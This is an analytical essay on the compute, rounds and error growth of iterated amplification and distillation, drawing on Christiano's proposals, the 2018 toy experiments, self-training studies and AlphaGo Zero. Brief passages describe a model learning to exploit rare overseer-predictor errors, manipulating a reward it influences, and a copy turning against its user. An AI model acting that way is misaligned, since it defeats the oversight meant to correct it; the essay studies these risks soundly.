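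A small typical error can also hide rare, large ones. Suppose the predictor is exactly right except on one attempt in 10,000, which it scores 1 when the overseer would give 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01. At $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, the overseer sees one of these misjudged attempts for every hundred million attempts the model makes, while reinforcement learning pushes the model towards them because they score well. The overseer will catch them more often as they become common, but by then the model has learned to produce them. Christiano accepted that adversarial errors like these set the lower limit on $\varepsilon$. He suggested that developers pick the most informative attempts for the overseer instead of drawing them at random. The correction then has to divide by each attempt's own chance of selection to keep the average correct.

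### When every example needs an amplified answer

Imitation has no cheap reward to fall back on, because the team's answer is the training data. The price of a round follows from the two rules of thumb for FLOP. Take a model with $N$ active parameters, and let $A$ count the tokens the team processes for each *distilled token*, meaning each token of the text the model then trains on. Generating that text takes $2NA$ FLOP per distilled token. If the model trains on it $E$ times, training takes $6NE$. Dividing gives

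$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2NA}{6NE} = \frac{A}{3E}.$$

A round with $D$ distilled tokens takes $2ND(A+3E)$ FLOP in total. Amplification and distillation use equal amounts of compute when $A = 3E$.

In the twelve-round example from the previous section, $A$ is 11. Generating all 120 million targets takes $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 3.7 times the $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP needed to train on them once. The twelve rounds take about $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in total. With ten passes over each target, training would take nearly three times as much compute as generation.

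Christiano's overseer uses 1,000 times as much compute as a model call. With two training passes over each example, generation takes $1{,}000/6$, or about 170, times as much compute as training and accounts for over 99% of the round's total. With ten passes, generation still takes about 33 times as much compute as training.

Approval-based amplification with the same overseer takes $2ND(4+\varepsilon A)$ of compute, ignoring the slowdown $s$, where $D$ now counts the tokens in the model's attempts. At $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, the factor in parentheses is 4.1, compared with 1,006 for imitation, so imitation takes about 245 times as much compute per token. Imitation could still take less compute overall, because a written answer gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a score is one number for a whole attempt. How much this helps is an empirical question.

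### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested imitative amplification on five toy tasks. In each task, the model receives a structure, such as a network of points, and answers questions about it.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up if the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 linked assignments? | 6,000 |
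| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values of all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The decomposer is the hand-written algorithm that stood in for the person. For the shuffling task, it splits a question about 40 repetitions into two questions about 20: where the item goes after the first 20, and where an item in that position goes after 20 more. The imitation decomposer, a model trained on the calls in the table, later replaced this algorithm.

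Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples to learn the same tasks, at least 400 times the number of calls amplification made to its expert. If a person spent five minutes on each of 24,000 decisions, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one employee. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more decisions, but they think learning to split a problem will generally still take far fewer resources than learning to solve it.

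Christiano and colleagues ran the model between 3 and 10 times to produce one target, and ran the imitation decomposer equally often. The model then trained on each question and answer about ten times before discarding the pair. With 6 to 20 calls of equal size and $E = 10$, the formula $A/(3E)$ gives a ratio of generation to training compute between 0.2 and 0.67. They report that generating a pair took about as long as training on it, which doubled the computation per question. That makes the actual ratio about 1, so the formula is too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 5. One likely reason is that they compared running times, and a network uses a chip less efficiently when it writes an answer token by token than when it trains on finished text.

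Amplification also took somewhat more training steps, perhaps partly because the team's answers were slightly worse than the model's answers to the subquestions. The team has to get several subanswers right to get one answer right. To keep the training target stable as the model changed, the team used an average of the model's parameters over about the last 1,000 batches instead of the newest version, which did not noticeably slow learning.

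The tenfold speed-up from reusing context applied to both amplification and distillation, so it lowers the total compute without changing the ratio between them much. By the end of training, the model answered 64 or 128 questions for each structure it read. A frontier developer would get a similar speed-up only with many training questions about each document.

These tasks were easy in ways that reduced the compute and time needed. The decomposer always knew a correct way to split the question. It could also ask simple factual questions, such as whether two points share a link, and get the right answer immediately without calling the model. The training questions covered every subquestion, whereas for realistic tasks someone would have to build that collection. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

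The compute result depends most on having a small team and reusing its answers many times. The inputs were lists of very short statements, and a few calls were enough to make progress on each question. A planner comparing transit systems might need long reports from dozens of copies, each reasoning at length before it answers. $A$ near 20 and $E$ near 10 should roughly double the compute. With $A = 1{,}000$ and $E = 2$, the same arithmetic gives a 170-fold increase.

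### What it costs to learn from a teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examines ordinary distillation, in which the teacher is a single model and takes little compute to run. The study trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. It counts training the student on one token as three forward passes of the student, and supplying the target for that token as one forward pass of the teacher. If both models are the same size, the teacher adds a third to the training compute, which is $A/(3E)$ with $A$ and $E$ both equal to 1.

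They then worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget. For students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets above about $10^{25}$ FLOP, the best plan splits compute equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. For students below about 3 billion parameters, almost all the compute goes to training the student and running the teacher. The best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because running a bigger one over so much text takes too much compute. A team with $A = 1{,}000$ is very far from any of these plans. There is a reason to use more compute on the teacher in amplification, since no other source can give good answers to the intended questions with less compute. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should look hard for smaller teams before using larger ones.

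According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation beats ordinary supervised training only below a compute threshold that grows with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Amplification easily meets the second condition, because its teacher is a team of copies of the current model. The comparison with supervised training matters less, because supervised training needs a supply of correct text.

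They also found that, beyond some point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. They attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, not simply to the difference in their sizes. If this carries over to amplification, a developer who uses a larger team, raising $A$ to get more out of each round, could pay more for a worse model. This is a risk to test for rather than a prediction, because the experiments used single teachers that supplied next-token probabilities for ordinary text.

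Developers have meanwhile found a way for a model to learn from a teacher after pretraining with much less compute. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates its own attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, and on its own mistakes instead of on text it would never have written. The teacher needs only a single forward pass over the finished attempt because it doesn't generate any text.

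The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same kind of starting point. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teachers, which were larger models that had themselves been through reinforcement learning. So the result, like the evidence from Redwood Research, covers only the distillation half of a round.

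Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from an AI company that offers model training as a service, gives FLOP counts for a similar experiment with a student of 8 billion parameters, which we can use to check the arithmetic. The figures assume a teacher of 32 billion parameters, whose calls take four times as much compute as the student's. The student uses one forward pass to write each token and the equivalent of three to train on it, so the two models should use about the same amount of compute. The post reports $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for the teacher and $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ for the student. For plain imitation of text written by the teacher, the rule predicts a teacher-to-student ratio of 1.3 with $A = 4$ and $E = 1$. The reported figures give 2.2, so the rule is off by less than a factor of two.

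On-policy distillation raised the student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 with about a thirtieth of the compute that plain imitation would have needed, though the imitation figure is extrapolated from a smaller run. Both methods began from a student that had already imitated 400,000 of a teacher's answers. That first stage took about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, seven times as much as the on-policy stage. If it is included in both totals, the saving falls from thirtyfold to a little over fourfold.

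The same experiment helps compare imitation with approval. Thinking Machines estimates that plain imitation would have taken roughly as much compute as reinforcement learning to gain the last ten points. If so, the extra information in written answers did little to offset the 245-fold difference per token. On-policy distillation did much better in a test with models of the same size. The company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation took fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because its attempts were shorter and its batches smaller.

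Amplification could use this technique. The team would collect its subanswers once, and the planner's final call would then grade several of the student's attempts at the same question, token by token. Each attempt takes the equivalent of five calls: one to write it, one to grade it and three to train on it. With $A = 1{,}000$ and one attempt per question, the total is about 1,000 calls. With 256 attempts per question, the subanswers add fewer than four calls to each attempt, for a total of about nine calls per attempt. This estimate is somewhat low because the planner has to read the subanswers every time it grades.

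Training on so many attempts at one question may be less wasteful than it sounds. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher's performance on AIME 2024. But that teacher started from the same model as the student and had a fairly narrow skill to pass on. The technique also works best when the student already produces text to which the teacher assigns high probability, so the company normally starts with imitation. A team that reaches an answer through a thousand calls might write something the model alone would almost never produce.

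The industry has adopted the method quickly. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra using feedback from more than ten specialised teacher models on the student's own attempts. A developer trying amplification would therefore already have most of the software needed for distillation.

### The price of model judges

Approval-based amplification needs judgements instead of answers, and some developers now use a model as a judge throughout reinforcement learning. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer hard questions by searching the web. The model alternates between two roles, planning the next search and adding what it found to a running summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, scored both roles at every turn against a fixed list of criteria.

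Each training step produced 256 attempts, of which 70 to 90 reached the judge. The rest ended early because of formatting errors, failed searches or too many turns. With about eight turns per attempt and two judgements per turn, each step needed 1,120 to 1,440 judge calls. Over 100 steps, this came to about 128,000 calls and 1.92 billion tokens, or 15,000 tokens per call. At $0.10 per million input tokens, the judge cost about $192. Training ran on 64 GPUs for about 90 hours, which costs $11,520 at an assumed $2 per GPU hour, so the judge added less than 2%.

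The benefit of this spending is less clear. Wu and colleagues put the cost at $54.90 for each point of accuracy gained over reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. That figure matches a gain of 3.5 points, but their results show a gain of 1.8 (from 48.9 to 50.7), or about $107 per point. The judge also helped only when training compared planning turns with other planning turns and summaries with other summaries. When training pooled the two roles, the average fell to 47.2, below the result without a judge.

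This judge was cheap because each judgement took one call to a small model. If a team had made every judgement at 1,000 times the price, judging would have cost $192,000, about 17 times as much as the GPUs. Consulting the team on one turn in a hundred would have cost $1,920, a sixth of the GPU cost, but the small model would then have had to predict the team's scores on the other turns.

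## Estimating how many rounds are needed

The total compute and time needed for iterated amplification depend on both the number of rounds and the length and compute of each round, and nobody knows how many rounds a frontier model would need. A developer could estimate the number from how many levels of subquestions the hardest questions require, or from how much more capable the model becomes in each round. Both estimates assume that the model keeps learning from the team of humans and model copies, but models trained by similar methods have usually stopped improving after a few rounds.

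### Rounds and depth

If each round adds one level to the tree that a call can replace, $n$ rounds reach depth $n$. When questions split into equal parts, depth grows slowly with the size of the problem. Halving a problem of size 64 six times leaves pieces of size 1, so it needs about six levels. For a problem of size $S$ that splits into $b$ equal parts at every level,

$$n = \frac{\log S}{\log b}.$$

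A problem of size one million takes about 20 rounds with two-way splits and 6 with ten-way splits. Doubling its size adds at most one round.

Uneven splits can need far more rounds than even ones. Christiano and colleagues split the shortest-path task into finding the first point on the route and then finding the distance from there to the end. Each split removes only one link, so a route of 64 links would take 63 rounds. Their random networks had two outgoing links per point on average, which kept most routes short. A research project in which every step depends on the one before may need many rounds, as a long route does.

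The formula also assumes that there are separate rounds to count. The 2018 experiments had none, because the model started on deeper questions while it was still improving on shallow ones. A developer can instead measure how much training each extra level takes. If the model needs $s_d$ batches of training to become reliable at depth $d$ after it has become reliable at depth $d-1$, the total compute is

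$$M = c\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n),$$

where $c$ is the compute per batch, including the team's calls. Christiano and colleagues used a similar threshold to set the difficulty. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased whenever the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the team's answers.

The delay between the model and its team gives a rough limit on how many rounds such a run is equivalent to. The team ran on parameters averaged over about 1,000 batches, so an improvement in the model took roughly that long to fully reach the team's answers. A run of 100,000 batches would then be equivalent to about 100 rounds at most. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a mixture of the two arrangements, in which a language model trains on problems it has written itself. The teacher is a running average of the student, but each round begins with a new set of problems, so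 the rounds can still be counted.

### Many models or one

If every round trains a separate model from scratch, $N$ models naively take $N$ times as much compute as one. In March 2017, Christiano thought this would dominate the overhead of iterated amplification, and that the method would have to avoid it to be workable.

One way to avoid it is to train the early models much less than the later ones. Suppose the final model takes $T$ units of compute and each earlier model takes a fraction $r$ of what its successor takes. The total for a long sequence is

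$$C = T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots).$$

Multiplying by $r$ gives the same series without its first term, so $C - rC = T$ and

$$C = \frac{T}{1-r}.$$

Christiano's example was $r = 20\%$, which gives $1.25\,T$, so the earlier models together add at most 25%, however many there are. They add at most 100% at $r = 50\%$ and at most 900% at $r = 90\%$.

The 20% is hard to meet over many rounds. In a sequence of twelve models, the first would get about one 49-millionth of the compute of the last. If the last took $10^{26}$ FLOP, the first would take $2 \times 10^{18}$. That might suit a developer who starts with a tiny model and enlarges it each round, but not one who starts from a pretrained frontier model, because then even the first round runs at full size. That developer has to save compute by following another of Christiano's suggestions and starting each model from the parameters of the previous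 one, so that each round needs compute only for the new training.

Christiano also suggested collapsing the sequence into a single model, which trains while copies of it help to define its reward. He thought this was more likely to be practical, but saw new risks. A model that influences its own reward could manipulate it in a way that rewards further manipulation. To prevent this, the person must sometimes judge without the model's help, or the team must sometimes use an old copy of the model. Either measure brings back some of the structure of separate rounds, though perhaps with less overhead. Some developers might also rely on slowing the learning algorithm so that the model never gets far ahead of its overseer. They can do this with a sequence of models by making each one only slightly more capable than the last, but it is harder with one model that never stops training.

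Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loop in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer their predecessor's answers to the original model's. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but this growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The experiments had no overseer, so they don't show that amplification would go the same way. If restarts turn out to be necessary for safety, they will add a lot of compute, because a restarted model has to relearn everything the earlier rounds taught.

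### How much pretraining a round is worth

A team is a way to use more *inference compute*, the compute a finished model uses when it runs, so the estimate from capability starts with how much extra training would give the same improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Multiplying inference compute by 10 improves a model about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by $10^{0.7} \approx 5$. He based the exponent of 0.7 on two studies that, in his reading, put it between 0.5 and 1.

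In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero's method, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. A model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

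Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment. They also studied repeated sampling, in which a language model attempts a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. In the table, an exchange rate of 0.7 means a tenfold increase in inference compute replaces about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute.

| Method | Source | Extra inference | Training it replaces | Exchange rate |
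|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex | Jones | 15× | 10× | 0.85 |
| Search in Hex, weaker players | Villalobos and Atkinson | about 40× | 10× | 0.6 |
| Sampling, answers expensive to check | Villalobos and Atkinson | about 28× | 10× | 0.7 |
| Sampling, answers cheap to check | Villalobos and Atkinson | 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 0.5 |

0.7 is a fair summary, but none of these experiments involved a team that splits a question into parts. The closest support comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, who judge that, on tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for inference could replace using about 100 times as much for training.

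Most newer figures come from the same two studies. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives an example that equates 100 times the inference with ten times the effective compute, a rate of 0.5. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* equates 1,000 times the inference with 100 times the training, a rate of 0.67. (At Jones's rate, matching 100 times the training would take only 225 times the inference.) *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) made new measurements on a 32-billion-parameter language model at successive points in its pretraining. The more training the model had, the less inference it needed to solve a given number of altered mathematics problems, but the results don't give a single rate.

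Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give a reason to doubt that a single rate exists. They fitted a formula to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The model's error after $k$ attempts at a problem has the form

$$L = E + f(N, D) + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}},$$

where $E$ is error that nothing removes, $f$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and $G$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. More attempts shrink only the last term. Once it is small, further attempts achieve almost nothing and only a larger or better-trained model helps. The exchange rate therefore falls as inference grows.

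With a fixed rate, the value of a round is easy to work out. If distillation keeps a share $\kappa$ of the team's advantage, one round is worth

$$g = 0.7\,\kappa\,\log_{10} A$$

tenfold increases in pretraining. A team with $A = 1{,}000$ gains $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. If distillation keeps half of that, the round is worth about 1, the same as ten times the pretraining. Two rounds would then match a hundredfold increase, which is roughly the difference between successive generations of GPT models.

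This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $\kappa$ for a team like this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a benchmark could make $\kappa$ look higher than it is. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, went through roughly 1,160 rounds of search and training, so each round was worth far less than a tenfold increase.

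The formula can also be used to find the most efficient team size. The gain from a round grows with the logarithm of $A$, while its compute grows in proportion to $A + 3E$, where $E$ here is the number of training passes over each answer. With $A = 11$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a round gains 0.36 orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold gain takes six rounds instead of two. But with two training passes, these six small rounds use about a twentieth of the compute of the two large rounds. The most efficient team has an $A$ of about 7 with two passes and about 17 with ten.

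That result depends on distillation losing a fixed share of the gain. If distillation instead loses a fixed amount, such as a factor of five per round, a team with $A = 5$ gains nothing and one with $A = 11$ needs nine rounds. A developer would want to measure this loss before choosing between many rounds that each use little compute and a few that each use a lot.

### What happens if the gains saturate

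If the first round gives a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude, and each later round gains half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the total approaches $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ orders of magnitude, so no number of rounds gets past a hundredfold increase. A developer who extrapolated from the first round would expect a thousandfold increase after three rounds but would never reach it. If each round keeps 80% of the previous gain, the limit is 5 orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold increase.

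Large teams can also run into limits within a round. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers are expensive to check, sampling is useful only up to about 28 times the original inference compute. A team with $A = 1{,}000$ and the same limit would gain 1 instead of 2.1, and would use about 35 times as much compute as a team that stopped at the limit. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combining methods to help somewhat, but usually by less than the sum of the separate gains.

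The exchange rate may not hold after distillation either. Once the model has learned what a search would find, the same search adds less. In Hex, the trade-off disappeared as players approached perfect play. Ord cites a more hopeful chart for language models, in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. But the chart compares differently trained models, so some of the improvement comes from training.

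### What repeated self-training has shown

Developers have often run a simpler method related to amplification, in which a model attempts a set of problems, trains on the attempts that pass some check, and repeats the process. STaR, published in 2022, kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. ReST-EM used a similar loop in 2023. In 2025, rStar-Math added a tree search over solution steps and ran four rounds.

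*Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on medical exam questions. With both methods, accuracy rose and then fell, perhaps because the model trained too much on problems it found easy. A version that collected more hard problems kept improving for all five rounds, but by less each time.

In other experiments, improvement stopped even sooner. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models learned from reasoning they had generated for questions with known answers. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds, then did not improve in the third. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then fell to 52.9. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas. On one test set, exact matches rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four rounds, then stayed around 69%. *ImProver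 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, and performance peaked at the second or third round, depending on the goal of the rewriting.

The largest gains were in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program checked every plan, and the next version of the model trained on the correct plans, including those from earlier rounds. When several plans solved the same task, the model trained only on the shortest. By the fifth round, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for two kinds of puzzle and 401% for the third.

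Most of this improvement came in the first three rounds. The model trained and tested on the same tasks because the experiment was meant to show whether it could learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. There is good evidence that it did. In a block-stacking puzzle, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth version found many of up to 35. This closely resembles what amplification needs, since solutions to small problems became material for solving larger ones. But Corrêa and colleagues prove that their procedure is a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, so the result is equally good evidence for reinforcement learning, the rival approach.

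*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory that accounts for both the rise and the plateau. A better model produces more answers that pass the check, so the next round has more to train on. This sustains the improvement for a while, but the theory predicts that the gains eventually level off. It also predicts that whether moving from easy problems to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture depends on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of samples.

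*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains the plateau differently: a model can improve only to the extent that it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In amplification, the corresponding gap is between the performance of the team and that of a single call to the model. A developer can measure this gap on questions kept out of training before starting another round. If the team no longer does better than the model, another round with the same team probably won't improve the model.

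The starting model also has to be good enough. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models of different sizes on logic puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% relative to its starting score. A model seemed to need a starting accuracy of about 30% before the check gave more signal than noise.

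Starting with more tasks can delay the plateau a little. *SWE-growth* (2026) used a fixed teacher to train a model to repair software, and stopped when the model's score on a separate set of tasks levelled off. The model reached 32.0% on a software benchmark with 101 starting tasks, and 33.3% with 1,000 tasks and additional rounds, but its score on a different benchmark fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

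In another part of their study, Roe and colleagues removed the check and trained models on their predecessors' answers for up to 20 cycles without selecting the better ones. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models trained on freely written documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In this sense the process is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. The study measured behaviour, not skill, but it fits the view that distillation adds nothing by itself and that any improvement has to come from the team.

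These results don't show that amplification is generally limited to three to five rounds, because most of the experiments gave the model the same kind of problem each time and had no planner to split it. In the 2018 toy tasks, the planner always had a correct way to split the question, and the model kept learning deeper levels until it could handle the largest problems. But a plan that needs twelve productive rounds from a frontier model has very little experimental support.

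### How errors grow

Even while the model is still gaining ability, its answers can become less reliable. Suppose each call is wrong 1% of the time, the errors are independent, and one wrong subanswer makes the team's answer wrong. With ten calls, the team is wrong with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

If the distilled model has the same error rate and ten copies of it form a new team, the next level is wrong 63% of the time, and the level after that is almost always wrong.

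This is close to the worst case. The loss per level was slight in the 2018 experiments, where the model kept practising shallow questions while it learned deeper ones and so had time to correct early mistakes. With real questions, an error also often leaves the final answer unchanged. For example, a wrong estimate of maintenance costs may not change which transit design is better.

The usual repair is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority is wrong with probability

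$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3,$$

which is 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If the team votes on every subanswer, ten of them contain an error only 0.3% of the time. That is below the original 1%, so errors shrink from one level to the next. Running the whole team three times and voting at the end takes about as many calls but leaves an error rate of 2.6%. Voting on subanswers also has a limit, though. If single calls are wrong more than about 3.5% of the time, a ten-call team makes more errors than a single call even with the votes.

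Voting raises the number of calls per training target from 11 to 31. This adds about 50% to the compute for a round with ten training passes over each answer, and multiplies it by 2.4 with one pass. The increase would be far larger without distillation, because three copies at every node of a depth-12 tree would multiply the number of leaves by $3^{12}$, or about 530,000.

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a more elaborate vote called *reliability amplification*. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. He was mainly worried about a copy that occasionally turns against its user, rather than ordinary mistakes. If each vote takes as much compute as a proposal, the team makes 61 calls per target. A round then takes about 2.2 times the original compute with ten training passes and 4.6 times with one. These figures exclude the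 discussion.

Voting also assumes that good answers agree. Christiano gave an example with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise that the others are good too, the vote can't reduce the 1% chance of picking the bad one. The same problem would come up with transit plans or research reports, where two good answers may share hardly any sentences.

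Voting also cannot remove errors that all the copies share. Suppose all the copies give the same wrong answer to 0.1% of questions, and each copy independently errs on another 0.9%. After a vote, the error rate is about 0.12% per subanswer, so the chance of at least one error in ten subanswers is about 1.2%, slightly more than the original 1%. Copies of one model have the same training and parameters, so this much overlap seems quite likely.

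The vote itself can also fail. Schulman (2003) discusses John von Neumann's proposal to build reliable computers from unreliable parts with three-way majority votes. This can't work if the part that takes the vote is wrong at least one time in six. Even a much more reliable part may not help amplification. If a model call is needed to decide which answers agree, and each call is wrong 1% of the time, the result of the vote is wrong about 1.03% of the time, which is no better than a single call. Short answers avoid this problem because a program can compare them exactly.

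Christiano expected that making the system more reliable would also make it somewhat less capable, because copies that check each other have less time to think about the question, so more rounds are needed. Suppose each round adds one unit of capability and multiplies errors by ten, while a repair step subtracts half a unit and divides errors by 100. Two rounds and one repair then add 1.5 units and leave the error rate unchanged, so the developer needs a third more rounds than the capability estimate alone would give.

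Approval-based amplification may need less of this repair. If the team misjudges 1% of attempts at random, the average reward changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reinforcement learning still steers the model away from very bad actions. Christiano thought imitation needed some form of reliability amplification. He warned that without it, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a strong system out of weaker ones.

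### Ord's reasons for doubt

Ord thought that repeated amplification and distillation might quickly make language models much more capable, with AlphaGo Zero as the proof of concept, but he was not at all sure it would work. He said it might plateau quickly, take too many steps, or take too long over each step. An early plateau is the most immediate worry, given the self-training results.

He also suggested that the number of parameters might have to grow rapidly for each new model to learn what the amplified one can do. In ordinary pretraining, a developer who uses ten times the compute typically makes the model about 3.2 times larger. If a round worth a tenfold increase needed the same growth, the model would be 1,000 times larger after six rounds. With the same number of training tokens and the same $A$ each time, the last round would take 1,000 times as much compute as a round with the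 original model. Because compute would grow by the same factor each round, all the earlier rounds together would add only 46% to the last one, but the last one might be unaffordable.

He also listed the possibility of years of engineering work to overcome obstacles along the way, which no formula for FLOP includes.

In a footnote to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord adds that the process may work in some domains, such as mathematics and coding, but not in others. Nearly all the successful self-training experiments used problems whose answers a program could check or people already knew. Christiano proposed amplification for problems without such answers. A developer could therefore get several good rounds on mathematics and still have little idea how many to expect on transit planning.

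## Costs measured in systems that were built

Published figures for several systems that use parts of amplification allow a rough check on the assumed team sizes, training passes and numbers of rounds. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is closest in structure to iterated amplification because it alternates amplification and distillation over many rounds. The language-model systems handle questions more like those amplification is meant for, but they leave out distillation.

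### Search and training in Go

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network to estimate, from a board position, the probability of each move and who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position the search hasn't yet evaluated, runs the network there once, and uses the result to update the estimates for the moves that led there. The share of simulations that went to each move is then a better guide to what to play than the network's original probabilities. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these shares, and its prediction of the winner towards the game's result.

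The search corresponds to the team, with an amplification factor $A$ of about 1,600, and the training is distillation. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the program played 29 million games over 40 days. Dividing that total by the batch size of 25,000 games gives the earlier figure of 1,160 rounds.

These figures are enough to estimate how the compute was divided. If a game lasts about 200 moves (an assumption), 29 million games contain 5.8 billion positions. Training used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion, so each position was worth about 1.1 training passes. The ratio of generation to training is then

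$$\frac{A}{3E} = \frac{1{,}600}{3 \times 1.1} \approx 490,$$

and self-play took about 99.8% of the compute.

The network's 40 blocks held about 47 million parameters, which it applied at each of the board's 361 points. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, one evaluation took $2 \times 4.7 \times 10^7 \times 361 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP. Self-play needed $5.8 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}600 \approx 9.3 \times 10^{12}$ evaluations, or $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That happens to be close to the total for the earlier twelve-round example, which used a much larger model and a much smaller team.

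The finished AlphaGo Zero could play a match on four TPUs, Google's AI chips, but training it took far more. Summaries sometimes mistakenly give four TPUs as the training hardware. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give 4.9 million games for a shorter, three-day training run, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. At 200 moves per game, that is over 12 years of searching, so roughly 1,500 searches must have run at once to finish in three days.

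AlphaZero provides a better check because DeepMind published the hardware used for both self-play and training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes 5,000 first-generation TPUs that played the games and 64 second-generation TPUs that trained the network, a ratio of 78 to 1. For Go, AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move, 21 million games and 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions. With the same assumed game length, $E$ is about 0.7 and the formula predicts a ratio of 390 to 1.

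So the formula is too high by a factor of five if the two kinds of chip count equally. That comparison is approximate because the chips belong to different generations and use different arithmetic. In the 2018 toy experiments, the formula was too low by up to a factor of five. A fivefold error in either direction matters for a budget, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about $A$, which could plausibly be 10 or 1,000.

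AlphaGo Zero also shows how much of a search's playing strength a single network call can reproduce. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move the network rated most probable. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, so this gap of 2,130 corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. The network alone was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, which had a rating of 3,144.

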